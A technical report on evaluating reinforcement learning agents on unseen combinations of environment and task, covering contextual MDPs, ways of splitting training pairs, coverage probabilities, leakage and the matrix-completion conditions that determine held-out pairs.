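# Testing reinforcement learning agents on unseen combinations of environment and task

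## Environments, tasks and held-out pairs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that earn reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers have traditionally tested an agent in exactly the environment they trained it in. Such a test is a poor guide to how a household robot will perform, because the robot will face many chores in many kitchens and cannot practise every chore in every kitchen. A more informative test trains the agent on some combinations, such as fetching a cup in kitchen 1 and washing a plate in kitchen 2, and then scores it on new combinations of the same kitchens and chores, such as washing a plate in kitchen 1.

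### One chore in one kitchen

At any moment the kitchen is in some state: where the robot stands, where the cup is, whether the cupboard is open. The robot takes an action, such as moving forward or closing its gripper, and the kitchen passes into a new state, partly by chance, because grippers slip. Each action brings a reward, perhaps 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 otherwise. The standard mathematical description of all this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

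- a set of states and a set of actions;
- p₀(s), the probability that a run starts in state s;
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ (the "dynamics");
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at most 1, which usually makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.

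A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to success, failure or the time limit. Training maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the next. With γ = 0.99, a cup that arrives after 10 steps is worth about 0.9 and one that arrives after 50 steps about 0.6, so the quicker robot scores better. Real robots rarely have access to the full state, so the policy has to work from a camera view.

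An agent can learn a policy in two main ways. In reinforcement learning proper, it tries actions, collects the rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more. This works without a teacher but may take an enormous number of tries. In imitation learning, the agent trains on recordings of an expert doing the task, learning to pick the action the expert picked in each state. Someone has to provide the expert, but the agent can learn without rewards.

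### What belongs to the kitchen and what to the chore

The environment is the world the agent acts in: its layout, appearance and dynamics. The task is what the agent should achieve there, expressed as a goal, an instruction or a reward function. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat. An agent trained to hold a residential building at 22°C faces a new task if it must hold the same building at 18°C. If it must instead hold an office block at 22°C, it faces the same task in a new environment, because the office warms and cools differently. The example can be extended to test an unseen combination by training the agent on the residential building at both temperatures and on the office at 22°C, then testing it on the office at 18°C.

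The line between environment and task is partly a convention. A rule that the robot must keep off a wet floor can be a penalty in the reward or a barrier in the environment. Washing a plate requires a dirty plate in the kitchen, so changing the chore also changes the starting state. The literature uses both terms loosely. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses both "environment" and "task" for a whole MDP. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "task" to mean an environment together with an objective.

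### The grid

One environment combined with one task makes a pair. With the environments on one axis and the tasks on the other, every pair is a cell in a grid:

| | Fetch a cup | Wash a plate | Wipe the table | Close the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 | seen | unseen | seen | unseen |
| Kitchen 2 | unseen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Kitchen 3 | unseen | seen | unseen | seen |
| Kitchen 4 | seen | unseen | unseen | unseen |

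The agent trains on seen pairs, and the researchers hold out unseen pairs for testing only. The split is the division of the grid into these two sets. This split has coverage, meaning that every kitchen and every chore occurs in at least one seen pair. Without coverage, the agent would encounter at least one kitchen or chore for the first time in the test.

Training an agent on every combination of environment and task soon becomes impractical, since 20 kitchens and 20 chores already make 400 pairs. In *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) aimed to train on a number of pairs that grows with the sum of environments and tasks, on the order of 40 for a grid of that size, and generalise to all the rest. Their main experiment uses more training pairs than that. It takes place in GridWorld, a set of 20 mazes of 16 × 16 cells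 that look alike but have different walls. Each of the 20 tasks is an instruction to collect two of five coloured treasures in a fixed order. The agent trains on 144 of the 400 pairs, chosen so that every maze and every task appears at least once, and is tested on the other 256. The positions of the agent and the treasures change at random from run to run, so the agent cannot replay a route even on a pair it has seen. A second experiment uses THOR, a simulator of photo-realistic rooms, with 19 scenes and 21 tasks such as putting a cabbage in the fridge.

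Hu and colleagues describe their problem setup as new. That is fair for combinations of environments and tasks, but Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016) had already combined robots with tasks in a similar way in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*. They trained one network module per robot and one per task, then joined modules to control robot-task combinations absent from training. Hu and colleagues later rebuilt this design as one of their baselines, with a module for each maze instead of each robot.

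Both axes can also be parts of the task. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026), a study of robot arms, crosses the places where a bowl can start with the places where it can end up. It withholds ten of these combinations and lists, for each, how many training tasks share its pick location and how many share its place location. Readers can use these counts to check how well the training tasks cover each withheld combination's two locations.

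### Three kinds of novelty

Hu and colleagues distinguish three settings by what is new at test time:

1. **A new pair of familiar parts.** The agent has trained in this environment and on this task, but never on the two together. In the table above, this is washing a plate in kitchen 1.
2. **A new environment or a new task.** A home robot moves to another home and does the same chores there, or it stays at home and takes on a new chore.
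3. **A new environment and a new task.** The robot moves house and has to do a chore it has never done anywhere.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, only the first setting is zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no demonstration of the test pair, no practice on it and no update to its weights before the test. During training, the system learns an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each environment and each task and stores it in a look-up table. To act on a pair, the system fetches the two embeddings and composes a policy from them. The policy for a new pair of familiar parts is available immediately because both embeddings are already in the table. A new maze has no embedding, so they freeze the rest of the network and fit one to a small amount of data, in their experiments a single demonstration. Even then, success rates were far lower than in the first setting.

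The need for a demonstration comes from the look-up table. A policy that takes its task as a written sentence can avoid this need because it can attempt a sentence it has never met, although it may not succeed. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test bed for humanoid robots that move about and handle objects, compares twelve policies on seen tasks, unseen tasks and unseen scenes. XR-1, the best of the twelve on unseen tasks, fell from 80.2% success on seen tasks to 25.2% on unseen ones. The "unseen scene" split combines new scenes with new task definitions, so a low score there cannot be traced to one change or the other.

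### The contextual Markov decision process

An MDP describes one cell of the grid. Kirk and colleagues describe the whole grid with a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context c to the MDP. The context can change only between episodes. It can determine the reward, the dynamics, the starting states and what the agent observes, but the set of actions is the same in every context. Each value of c defines one ordinary MDP.

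For the kitchens, c is the pair (kitchen, chore). The set of all contexts is the full grid, the training set C_train holds the seen pairs, and the test set C_test holds the unseen ones. The goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the total reward in an episode, averaged over the contexts in C_test. The agent may or may not have access to c. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues it does, because the system needs the identity of the maze and the task to look up their embeddings. The problem is harder without that access, as when a robot has to work out from its camera which kitchen it is in.

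Kirk and colleagues call testing on new pairs of familiar parts "combinatorial interpolation". In their example, training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that the agent has met separately. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, because no training run had friction that low. Kitchens and chores have no numerical order, so one kitchen cannot lie between two others. For such factors, Kirk and colleagues rank unseen combinations as harder than interpolating between the values of an ordered factor, and easier than handling an entirely new value.

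The formalism is deliberately permissive. It does not require a context to have two parts, or kitchen 1 to keep its layout when the chore changes. Kirk and colleagues note that one could construct cases where the training contexts provide no useful information about the test contexts. Success on unseen pairs therefore depends on further structure in the grid that an arbitrary collection of MDPs lacks.

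### Neighbouring tests

Testing an agent on new levels of one game fits the same formalism, but a good score does not show that the agent can recombine what it has learned. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, a random seed generates each level. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels, without further training. The agent's goal is the same on every level of a game, so there is no task axis. The seed also determines many features of a level at once, so a researcher who controls only the seed cannot arrange for a test level to be a new combination of parts the agent has already met.

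Meta-learning differs in letting the agent learn from experience at test time. The agent trains on many MDPs so that it can learn a new one quickly. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that trains across many kitchens so that it can adapt to a new one, where the pots and spices may be in different places. It is tested over several episodes in the same new kitchen, and the first K may be unscored practice. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which describes an influential early method, likewise uses K practice runs on the new task, with their rewards, to adjust the policy. Even when K is zero, the score includes later episodes in which the agent benefits from earlier ones, so only the first episode is comparable to a zero-shot test.

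Kirk and colleagues allow a policy with memory to adapt during that first episode. A robot may open three cupboards, find the cups in the third and remember where they were, but the time it spends searching counts against it.

The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" is more confusing because it often has a narrower meaning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define a zero-shot agent as one that explores or studies a given environment without rewards and can then perform any task in that environment with no further learning or planning. They leave out even slight changes to the environment. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, formally define the problem as a family of MDPs that share their states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution and discount, and differ only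 in the reward function. In the grid, the agent studies one row and must then handle every column in it. Jeen uses the phrase more broadly, for any new task or domain that the agent must handle without practice.

The two meanings also differ over what the agent may receive at test time. In the narrower usage, the agent must receive the new reward function, often as a batch of states labelled with their rewards. Touati and colleagues call learning from such a batch few-shot, and reserve "truly zero-shot" for cases where the reward function is given explicitly. Grigsby and colleagues describe zero-shot reinforcement learning as unsuited, by design, to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where the agent must do well on its first attempt with no prior data from the test task.

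Grigsby and colleagues also tested methods built for one environment on several. In their ColorGrid, a small world of square cells, the environment determines how the cells are arranged and the objective determines how much reward each cell gives. Zero-shot models trained on a single arrangement adapted to new rewards over six test episodes, but the same models could no longer adapt when training covered several arrangements. A policy with no estimate of which arrangement it is in can only learn a compromise, which is generally wrong for each arrangement. When Grigsby and colleagues added a component that infers the arrangement from the agent's recent movements, the models could adapt again.

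## Choosing which pairs to train on and which to hold out

The same grid of pairs can be split into training and held-out sets in many ways, and the choice of split can matter more than the choice of learning method. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms on some combinations of equipment and objective and tested them on others. One of their methods succeeded on 88% of the unseen combinations under one split and 10% to 25% under another. A success rate on unseen pairs is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs the researchers held out and how closely they resemble the training pairs.

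### Four ways to split a grid

In a random split with coverage, the researchers choose the seen pairs at random, subject to the coverage condition. With enough pairs, this is a mild test, because for a typical unseen pair the agent has already worked in that kitchen on several other chores and done that chore in several other kitchens.

In a diagonal split, each kitchen appears with exactly one chore and each chore in exactly one kitchen. A 10 × 10 grid has 10 seen pairs and 90 unseen ones, and 10 is the fewest seen pairs that can include every kitchen and every chore. The agent can score perfectly in training by recognising the kitchen and ignoring the instruction, since the chore in kitchen 3, for example, is always washing a plate. Training doesn't penalise this shortcut, so a low score on the unseen pairs may be due to the split as much as to the agent.

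In a block split, the seen pairs fill a rectangle, such as every combination of five kitchens and five chores. Every pair outside the rectangle includes a kitchen or a chore that the agent has never met, so there is no coverage. Hu and colleagues built a block split from ten mazes and ten tasks, leaving another ten of each entirely new. They then gave the system one demonstration of each pair that joined a familiar part to a new one. In their table, the success rate is 50.5% for new mazes with familiar tasks, 21.5% for familiar mazes with new tasks, and 13.5% for pairs in which both parts were new. In the supplement, however, they describe transfer to new tasks as easier than transfer to new mazes, so two columns of the table may be swapped.

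A restricted split limits the training pairs that include one particular environment or task. For example, kitchen 10 might appear in training with only one chore, while the other nine kitchens appear with many. The agent gets plenty of evidence about how kitchens and chores each affect what it must do, and is then tested on whether it can do all the other chores in kitchen 10.

| Split | Seen pairs in a 10 × 10 grid | How often the agent meets each part | What the unseen pairs test |
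|---|---|---|---|
| Random with coverage | 10 or more | At least once, usually several times | Filling gaps in a well-sampled grid |
| Diagonal | 10 | Once | Telling two parts apart that always occur together |
| Block | For example 25 | Five times or never | Handling new kitchens and chores |
| Restricted | For example 1 in one row and 40 in the rest | One part once, the others often | Generalising from one example of a part |

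### How many random pairs give coverage

Random drawing does not guarantee coverage, and in a sparse grid it usually fails. Suppose a researcher draws 20 of the 100 pairs in a 10 × 10 grid. There are C(100, 20) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A given row has 10 cells, so C(90, 20) of those draws miss it completely. The probability that the row is empty is

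C(90, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.095.

A random draw of training pairs leaves an average of about 1.9 of the grid's 20 rows and columns empty, and each empty one is a kitchen or chore missing from training. The probability that every kitchen and chore appears in training is only about 9%, calculated by inclusion-exclusion over the 10 rows and 10 columns.

| Seen pairs | Chance that a given row is empty | Expected number of empty rows and columns |
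|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.33 | 6.6 |
| 20 of 100 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.023 | 0.46 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 144 of 400 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

The last line is the main GridWorld split of Hu and colleagues, a random draw with coverage. At that density the coverage condition rarely matters, because a draw without it would miss an environment or task about once in 250 attempts. With 20 pairs in the smaller grid, redrawing until nothing is missing takes about eleven attempts on average. Placing a random diagonal first and filling in the rest is quicker, but it makes some covered splits more likely than others, so the method of drawing belongs in the write-up.

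Coverage is also a weak requirement, because it guarantees only one seen pair in each row and column. In the draw of 20 pairs, each row or column has a 27% chance of containing exactly one, so we can expect about five of the 20 rows and columns to do so. For those kitchens and chores, the random split is as severe as a restricted one. The average success rate then mixes easy and hard cells in proportions that depend on the draw. Reporting the number of seen pairs in each row and column would let a reader separate them.

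### Success as the seen share grows

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of density on a grid of ten mazes and ten tasks. They trained their system with 10, 20, 30 and up to 80 seen pairs and published the success rate for every pair. The 10-pair split is a diagonal because 10 pairs can cover the grid only if each maze and each task appears once. With this split, the system succeeded on 96% of runs on seen pairs and 10% of runs on unseen pairs, and none of the 90 unseen pairs had a success rate above 40%.

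| Seen pairs | Mean success over all 100 pairs | Mean success on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.45 | at least 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.71 | at least 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.89 | at least 0.82 |

The lower bounds follow from the whole-grid means. With 20 seen pairs, for example, the 100 success rates add up to 45.1. The seen pairs can account for at most 20 of that, which leaves at least 25.1 for the 80 unseen pairs.

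Doubling the seen pairs again, from 40 to 80, raises the whole-grid mean only from 0.89 to 0.93. Hu and colleagues observe that gains slow once the seen share reaches 40%, and their abstract reports high success on all pairs after learning from only that share. The curve flattens partly because, with 40 seen pairs, success on unseen pairs is already close to success on seen ones, which leaves little room for improvement. Success on a harder set of tasks may level off at a different point.

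A curve from one grid size also doesn't show whether success depends on the share of pairs seen in training or on the number of tasks seen per maze. In a 10 × 10 grid, a 40% share also means that each maze appears with four tasks on average. If four tasks per maze are enough, a 20 × 20 grid would need 80 training pairs, or 20%, and the required share would keep falling as the grid grew. If a 40% share is required at every size, the 20 × 20 grid would need 160 pairs, and the number of training pairs would grow with the product of mazes and tasks rather than their sum. The 144-pair split doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it has a share of 36% and more than seven tasks per maze. Repeating the curve on grids of several sizes would show which one holds.

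Scores in the 20-pair matrix vary widely between cells, which an average would hide. The system saw one task, collecting the orange treasure and then the red, in only one maze. Hu and colleagues cite its good scores on this task in other mazes as a sign that it had learned to recombine its parts. It scored 60% in one of those mazes and 50% in another, but it never succeeded in four of the ten mazes.

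A single draw of seen pairs may also happen to hold out easy or hard combinations. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in the neighbouring field of visual puzzles, where models apply sequences of operations, such as a rotation followed by a shift, to shapes on a grid. Each kind of split comes in five versions with different sequences, because sequences of shifts may be easier than sequences of rotations. The paper also tests unseen combinations and changed surroundings (larger grids, more objects) in separate splits, so that a fall in the score has one possible source.

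### The same methods under a uniform and a restricted split

CompoSuite is a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation with four axes instead of two. Each combination has a robot arm (four commercial models), an object (box, hollow box, plate or dumbbell), an obstacle (a doorway, one of two walls, or nothing) and an objective (pick and place, push, drop in a trash can, or put on a shelf). CompoSuite calls each of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations a task, but in this report only the objective is the task, and the arm, object and obstacle belong to the environment.

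Hussing and colleagues released four datasets of differing quality for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data without interacting with the environment. Each dataset contains one million steps of experience for each of the 256 combinations. The expert dataset comes from an agent trained to 90% success on every combination, and the medium dataset comes from an agent with 30% success. The "warmstart" dataset contains the early attempts of agents that succeeded about 1% of the time. The fourth contains the experience an agent collected while training to reach 30% success.

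The published lists of training combinations include a uniform split and a restricted split. The uniform split uses 224 randomly chosen combinations for training and the other 32 for testing. The restricted split is built around one component, such as the IIWA robot arm. Its training set has one combination that uses that component and 55 that do not, and its test set has the remaining 63 combinations that use it. The table gives success on unseen combinations after training on expert data. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, and implicit Q-learning also uses the recorded rewards. The modular versions have a separate piece of network for each component.

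| Method | Uniform split | Restricted: IIWA arm | Restricted: pick and place | Restricted: hollow box | Restricted: object wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 68% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| Modular behavioural cloning | 88% | 11% | 13% | 25% | 10% |
| Modular implicit Q-learning | 86% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 4% |

Under the restricted splits, the methods succeeded on 64% to 99% of the combinations they had trained on, so poor training does not explain their failures on held-out combinations. The modular networks help under every split, but a large gap remains. It is unclear which of the two modular methods is better under restriction, because results vary widely across the three training runs (11% plus or minus 11 points for modular behavioural cloning on the IIWA arm).

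Part of the contrast comes from how close the test combinations are to the training ones. Each CompoSuite combination has 12 neighbours that differ from it in a single component. On average, 10.5 of an unseen combination's neighbours are in the training set under the uniform split, compared with about one under the restricted split. An agent tested under the uniform split has nearly always trained with the same arm, object and obstacle on a different objective, and has trained on most other single-component changes too.

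The restricted split also has a quarter as many training combinations as the uniform split, 56 against 224, so seeing a component in only one combination may not explain the whole fall in performance. A uniform split with 56 training combinations would separate the two effects, but the comparison lacks one. Hussing and colleagues conclude that their methods need many varied combinations for every component, and both differences between the splits are consistent with this.

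Another split from Hussing and colleagues limits how many combinations have expert data. The agent gets expert recordings for 76 combinations, which include every component equally often, and warmstart recordings for 148 more. The average success rate in this mixture is about 31%, close to that of the medium dataset. If the agents could extract each component from the expert recordings and reuse it, they should do at least as well with the mixture as with medium data. But their success rates on the 32 unseen combinations were between 7% and 18%, compared with 21% to 38% after training only on medium data. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the agents learned something like an average policy.

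### Spending a fixed budget of training pairs

Someone who has to record every demonstration by hand wants the arrangement that teaches the most for the effort. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compare several arrangements, counting effort as the number of times someone has to change a factor such as the table texture or the position of the object. Besides random and diagonal designs they try two others:

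- The L design varies one factor at a time from a fixed starting point. In the kitchen grid it has the robot do every chore in kitchen 1, then one chore in every other kitchen.
- The stair design changes one factor, then the other, and keeps going: cup in kitchen 1, cup in kitchen 2, plate in kitchen 2, plate in kitchen 3.

The stair and the L each need 19 pairs to cover a 10 × 10 grid. Most environments and tasks appear in two pairs in a stair, while in an L one environment and one task appear in ten pairs each and all the others appear in only one.

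In simulation, the diagonal, L and stair designs generally beat random sampling for the same number of changes. The diagonal's success here seems inconsistent with the 10% reported by Hu and colleagues, but the difference probably comes from the kind of factor being varied. Gao and colleagues vary things such as table texture, camera position and distracting objects while the job stays the same, and a policy can often handle a new texture by ignoring it. A GridWorld policy has to use both the maze and the order of the treasures. Some factors also take more effort to change than others. Gao and colleagues point out that an L may be the practical choice when changing one factor requires moving to another room, since most of the recording can then take place in one spot.

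Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, go further and fit the arrangement to the agent's weaknesses. Their robot policies follow instructions made of a verb, a size, a colour, an object and a location. When trained on a diagonal, the policies tended to follow the colour and neglect the verb and the size. Their "V" design therefore adds demonstrations for the neglected factors. It includes the diagonal, the cells next to it, and one full line of the grid for each neglected factor. They compared designs with the same number of demonstrations and factor changes. V beat the better of L and random sampling by 10 points when colour and object varied, and by 7 when colour and location varied. When all five factors varied, V did better with 400 demonstrations than the others did with 800.

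V does not always beat random sampling. When verb and size varied, one policy reached 51% with V and 68% with random sampling. Qi and colleagues think this is because size is hard to judge from the scene, so extra demonstrations of it help less reliably. Random sampling is a reasonable default when nobody yet knows what the agent will neglect.

### Holding out a pairing the agent may not need

In *BabyAI++*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020) hold out pairings of appearance and dynamics, both of which belong to the environment. Their agent moves through a small grid world with coloured floor tiles. Traps end the episode, sticky tiles take three actions to leave, and slippery tiles take less time to cross than ordinary floor. The link between colour and effect changes from one episode to the next, and the agent receives a short text describing the effect of each colour. In the simplest level,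 blue tiles in training are either traps or sticky, and green tiles are either slippery or sticky. The test adds blue slippery tiles and green traps, which an agent that understands the text should be able to handle immediately.

The test configuration allows every pairing, including those used in training, so its success rate mixes seen and unseen pairings. If each of the two colours draws one of the three effects independently and with equal probability, 4/9 of test episodes contain no new pairing. One model, which uses the text to adjust how it processes the image, fell from 98.6% success in training to 85.5% in the test. If it still scored 98.6% on the familiar episodes, it scored about 75% on the rest, a drop of about 24 points rather than 13. A test set in which every episode contains an unseen pairing would measure this drop without these assumptions.

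A second problem, which rearranging the pairs would not fix, is that most episodes at this level evidently do not depend on knowing what a blue tile does. A held-out pairing tests recombination only if an agent that gets it wrong fails the episode. A model that could not read the text, and so could not know what a blue tile did in a given episode, still succeeded in 93.7% of test episodes. On a harder level, three of the four models scored higher in the test than in training. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make sure that solving a level requires the text, and that random text helped nearly as much as real descriptions.

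### Leakage

A pair can be absent from the training set even though most of what it involves is present. In GridWorld, the 20 tasks share only five colours, so each colour occurs in eight of them. If 36% of all pairs are seen and "red, then blue" in maze 7 is not, there is still a chance of about 92% that the agent has practised fetching both the red and the blue treasure in that maze, as parts of other tasks. The chance that it has fetched red first in one task there and blue second in another is about 55%. Tasks in the THOR experiment also share parts, because the 21 tasks combine seven objects with three places to put them.

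The split is still valid, because the agent is supposed to reuse familiar pieces and it still has to find its way to the treasures. But the split only tests whether the agent can do two practised subtasks in a new order, in a maze it knows. A stricter split would choose a colour for each maze and withhold every task in that maze that involves that colour.

Layouts can overlap as well. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tests Curator, a method that builds a library of reusable pieces, on held-out levels of two games. The held-out Zelda levels differ from the training levels only in layout, while the held-out BabyAI levels require new combinations. On Zelda, Curator succeeded about 48% of the time and led WorldCoder, a rival method, by 8 to 12 points, a smaller lead than on BabyAI. The paper's explanation is that WorldCoder writes its reward functions for particular missions, and these still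 work when only the layout changes. Test levels that nearly duplicate training levels can therefore inflate every method's score and hide differences between methods.

Synthetic data make it harder to separate training pairs from test pairs. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) trains generative models on one set of CompoSuite combinations, uses them to generate data for the held-out combinations, and then trains policies on that data. The paper presents the results as zero-shot, and the training includes no real data from the test combinations. But the policy is still trained on synthetic data about those combinations, so the result is not zero-shot in the sense used here and is not directly comparable with that of an agent that had no training on them. Using scores on the test pairs to choose which version of an agent to report is a less obvious form of leakage.

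Prior exposure to a held-out combination is hardest to rule out when a policy is pretrained. Many current robot policies start from a model trained on a large collection of robot recordings, to which researchers add a small set of their own. On a real robot, Gao and colleagues found that a policy built this way succeeded in 59 of 90 settings that test new combinations, while the same design without the earlier collection succeeded in 28. They interpret the difference as evidence that prior data help a policy to compose. That may be right, but a large collection might also contain something close to a held-out combination, and the two counts are consistent with either explanation. To tell which is correct, researchers would have to search the earlier recordings for each held-out combination, or pretrain again with any matching recordings removed.

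Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by training small models from scratch, because the training data of large models are often opaque. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the systems people actually use. Pretrained systems can still provide evidence, but their failures are more informative than their successes. A high score on "unseen" pairs may reflect examples of those pairs in recordings that nobody checked. The pretrained policies of Qi and colleagues reach for the blue object whatever the verb, and an overlooked example in the pretraining data cannot explain that failure, since it would have made the test easier.

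## When the seen pairs determine the unseen ones

Even when a split has no leakage, the seen pairs may not contain enough information to determine the right behavior on the unseen ones. An agent that has seen every kitchen and every chore still has to work out how a kitchen and a chore combine. This is easiest to see when each pair has a single number instead of a whole policy.

### Three known cells

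Suppose the number is how many minutes a chore takes, and we know three of the four:

| | Fetch a cup | Wash a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Kitchen 2 | 3 | ? |

Fetching a cup takes one and a half times as long in kitchen 2 as in kitchen 1. If kitchen 2 slows every chore by the same factor, washing a plate there takes 4 × 3/2 = 6 minutes. Such a table has rank one, meaning that each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. But fetching a cup also takes one minute longer in kitchen 2, perhaps because the robot has to cross a hall first. If kitchen 2 adds a minute to every chore, washing a plate there takes 5 minutes. Both rules fit the three known entries exactly, so measuring those entries more precisely would not help choose between them.

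The missing entry can also fall between these two answers. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025), which concerns workers and firms, combines both rules by modeling each entry as α + ψ + βαψ, where α belongs to the row and ψ to the column. In the kitchen table, the missing entry is then (5 + 12β)/(1 + 2β), which is 5 when β is 0 and approaches 6 as β grows.

The diagonal has coverage, since it includes an entry from every row and column, but it doesn't determine the other entries even if we know the rule. Suppose we know the 2 in the top left and a 6 in the bottom right. In a rank-one table, the other two entries must multiply to 12, so they could be 4 and 3, 1 and 12, or infinitely many other pairs. In an additive table, they must sum to 8, which also allows infinitely many pairs.

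### Connecting kitchens and chores

A graph with a node for every environment and every task, and a link for every seen pair, shows which entries a known rule determines. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins every two nodes, the seen entries of a rank-one table determine the rest, provided none of them is zero. Kitchen 1's factor can be set to 1, because doubling every kitchen's factor and halving every chore's leaves the products unchanged. This gives the factor of each chore seen in kitchen 1, then of each kitchen linked to one of those chores, and so on along the links. The calculation can't continue past a zero entry, because the next step would divide by zero.

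*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) shows that if the graph is disconnected, at least two rank-one tables always fit the seen entries. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that for additive tables, a connected graph determines the differences between rows and between columns. In that paper, the rows and columns are AI models and the software scaffolds that run them.

Connecting |E| environments and |T| tasks into one group takes at least |E| + |T| − 1 links, because each link can merge at most two groups. A 10 × 10 grid therefore needs at least 19. The diagonal split leaves ten separate groups, while the L and stair designs connect everything with exactly 19 links.

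The four-kitchen grid introduced earlier has coverage but is not connected. Its seen pairs link kitchens 1 and 4 to fetching a cup and wiping the table, and kitchens 2 and 3 to washing a plate and closing the fridge, but no seen pair joins the two groups. According to *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012), the known entries of a rank-one table determine exactly those missing entries whose row and column lie in the same group. Only two of the ten unseen pairs meet this condition, wiping the table in kitchen 4 and closing the fridge in kitchen 2. One more seen pair that joins the groups, such as washing a plate in kitchen 1, would determine all the others.

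Sparse random splits that have coverage are often not connected. About 9% of the possible draws of 20 pairs from a 10 × 10 grid have coverage, but only 2.7% are connected, so roughly seven in ten covered draws leave some entries undetermined. At 40 pairs, nearly every covered draw is connected.

Links beyond the minimum are also useful. With exactly 19 pairs, a rank-one table and an additive table can both fit any non-zero entries, so the training data contain no evidence about which rule holds. Each additional seen pair closes a loop in the graph and provides a check on both rules. In the small table, observing that the plate takes 6 minutes in kitchen 2 would rule out addition.

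One factor per kitchen is rarely enough, since a kitchen might be slow for carrying things and quick for washing them. With d features, each kitchen and each chore has d numbers, and an entry is the sum of d products. The table then has rank at most d and d(|E| + |T| − d) free numbers, or 36 for a 10 × 10 table of rank two. A connected graph is no longer enough to determine the table. *Sufficient conditions for bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (2025) proves that the seen pairs determine a typical table if their graph stays connected after the removal of any k nodes, where k depends on the rank. Hu and colleagues' aim to learn from a number of pairs that grows with |E| + |T| is therefore reasonable if the table's rank stays fixed as the grid grows. If larger grids bring new kinds of interaction, the number of pairs needed grows faster.

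### Three covered blocks and an uncovered fourth

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, extend this reasoning from exact tables to noisy data and learned features. They want to predict a number z from a pair (x, y), which here could be a kitchen and a chore. They assume that the expected value of z is an inner product,

E[z | x, y] = ⟨f(x), g(y)⟩,

where f turns a kitchen into a list of features and g turns a chore into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the prediction. This is a bilinear predictor, meaning that it is linear in each list when the other stays fixed.

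The kitchens and the chores each fall into two groups:

| | Chores, group 1 | Chores, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens, group 1 | covered | covered |
| Kitchens, group 2 | covered | not covered |

In the simplest case, with exact low rank and no noise, the fourth block M₂₂ can be calculated from the other three blocks, M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₁. The formula is M₂₂ = M₂₁M₁₁⁺M₁₂, where M₁₁⁺ is a generalised inverse of M₁₁. In the two-kitchen table, this gives 3 × ½ × 4 = 6.

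The formula works only if every feature present in the fourth block is also present in the first. Suppose the group 2 kitchens have gas hobs and the group 2 chores involve cooking. If a gas hob matters only when the robot cooks, its effect never appears in the three covered blocks. Simchowitz and colleagues give a numerical version, in which the correct answer is 1 throughout the covered blocks and 1 + γ² in the fourth. A predictor that always outputs 1 has zero training error but is wrong on every pair in the fourth block.

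Their formal condition compares how strongly the features vary in each direction:

E₂[f fᵀ] ≼ κ · E₁[f fᵀ],

and likewise for g. E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two groups, κ is a constant, and ≼ means that in no direction is the left side larger than the right. A feature that is absent from group 1 violates the condition however large κ is.

This requirement limits how sparse the training pairs can be. In a 10 × 10 grid, if the first block is a single kitchen and a single chore, the three covered blocks form an L of 19 pairs, and the condition can hold only when one feature explains the whole table. A 2 × 2 first block allows two features and needs 36 seen pairs, which is also the number of free values in a rank-two table of this size.

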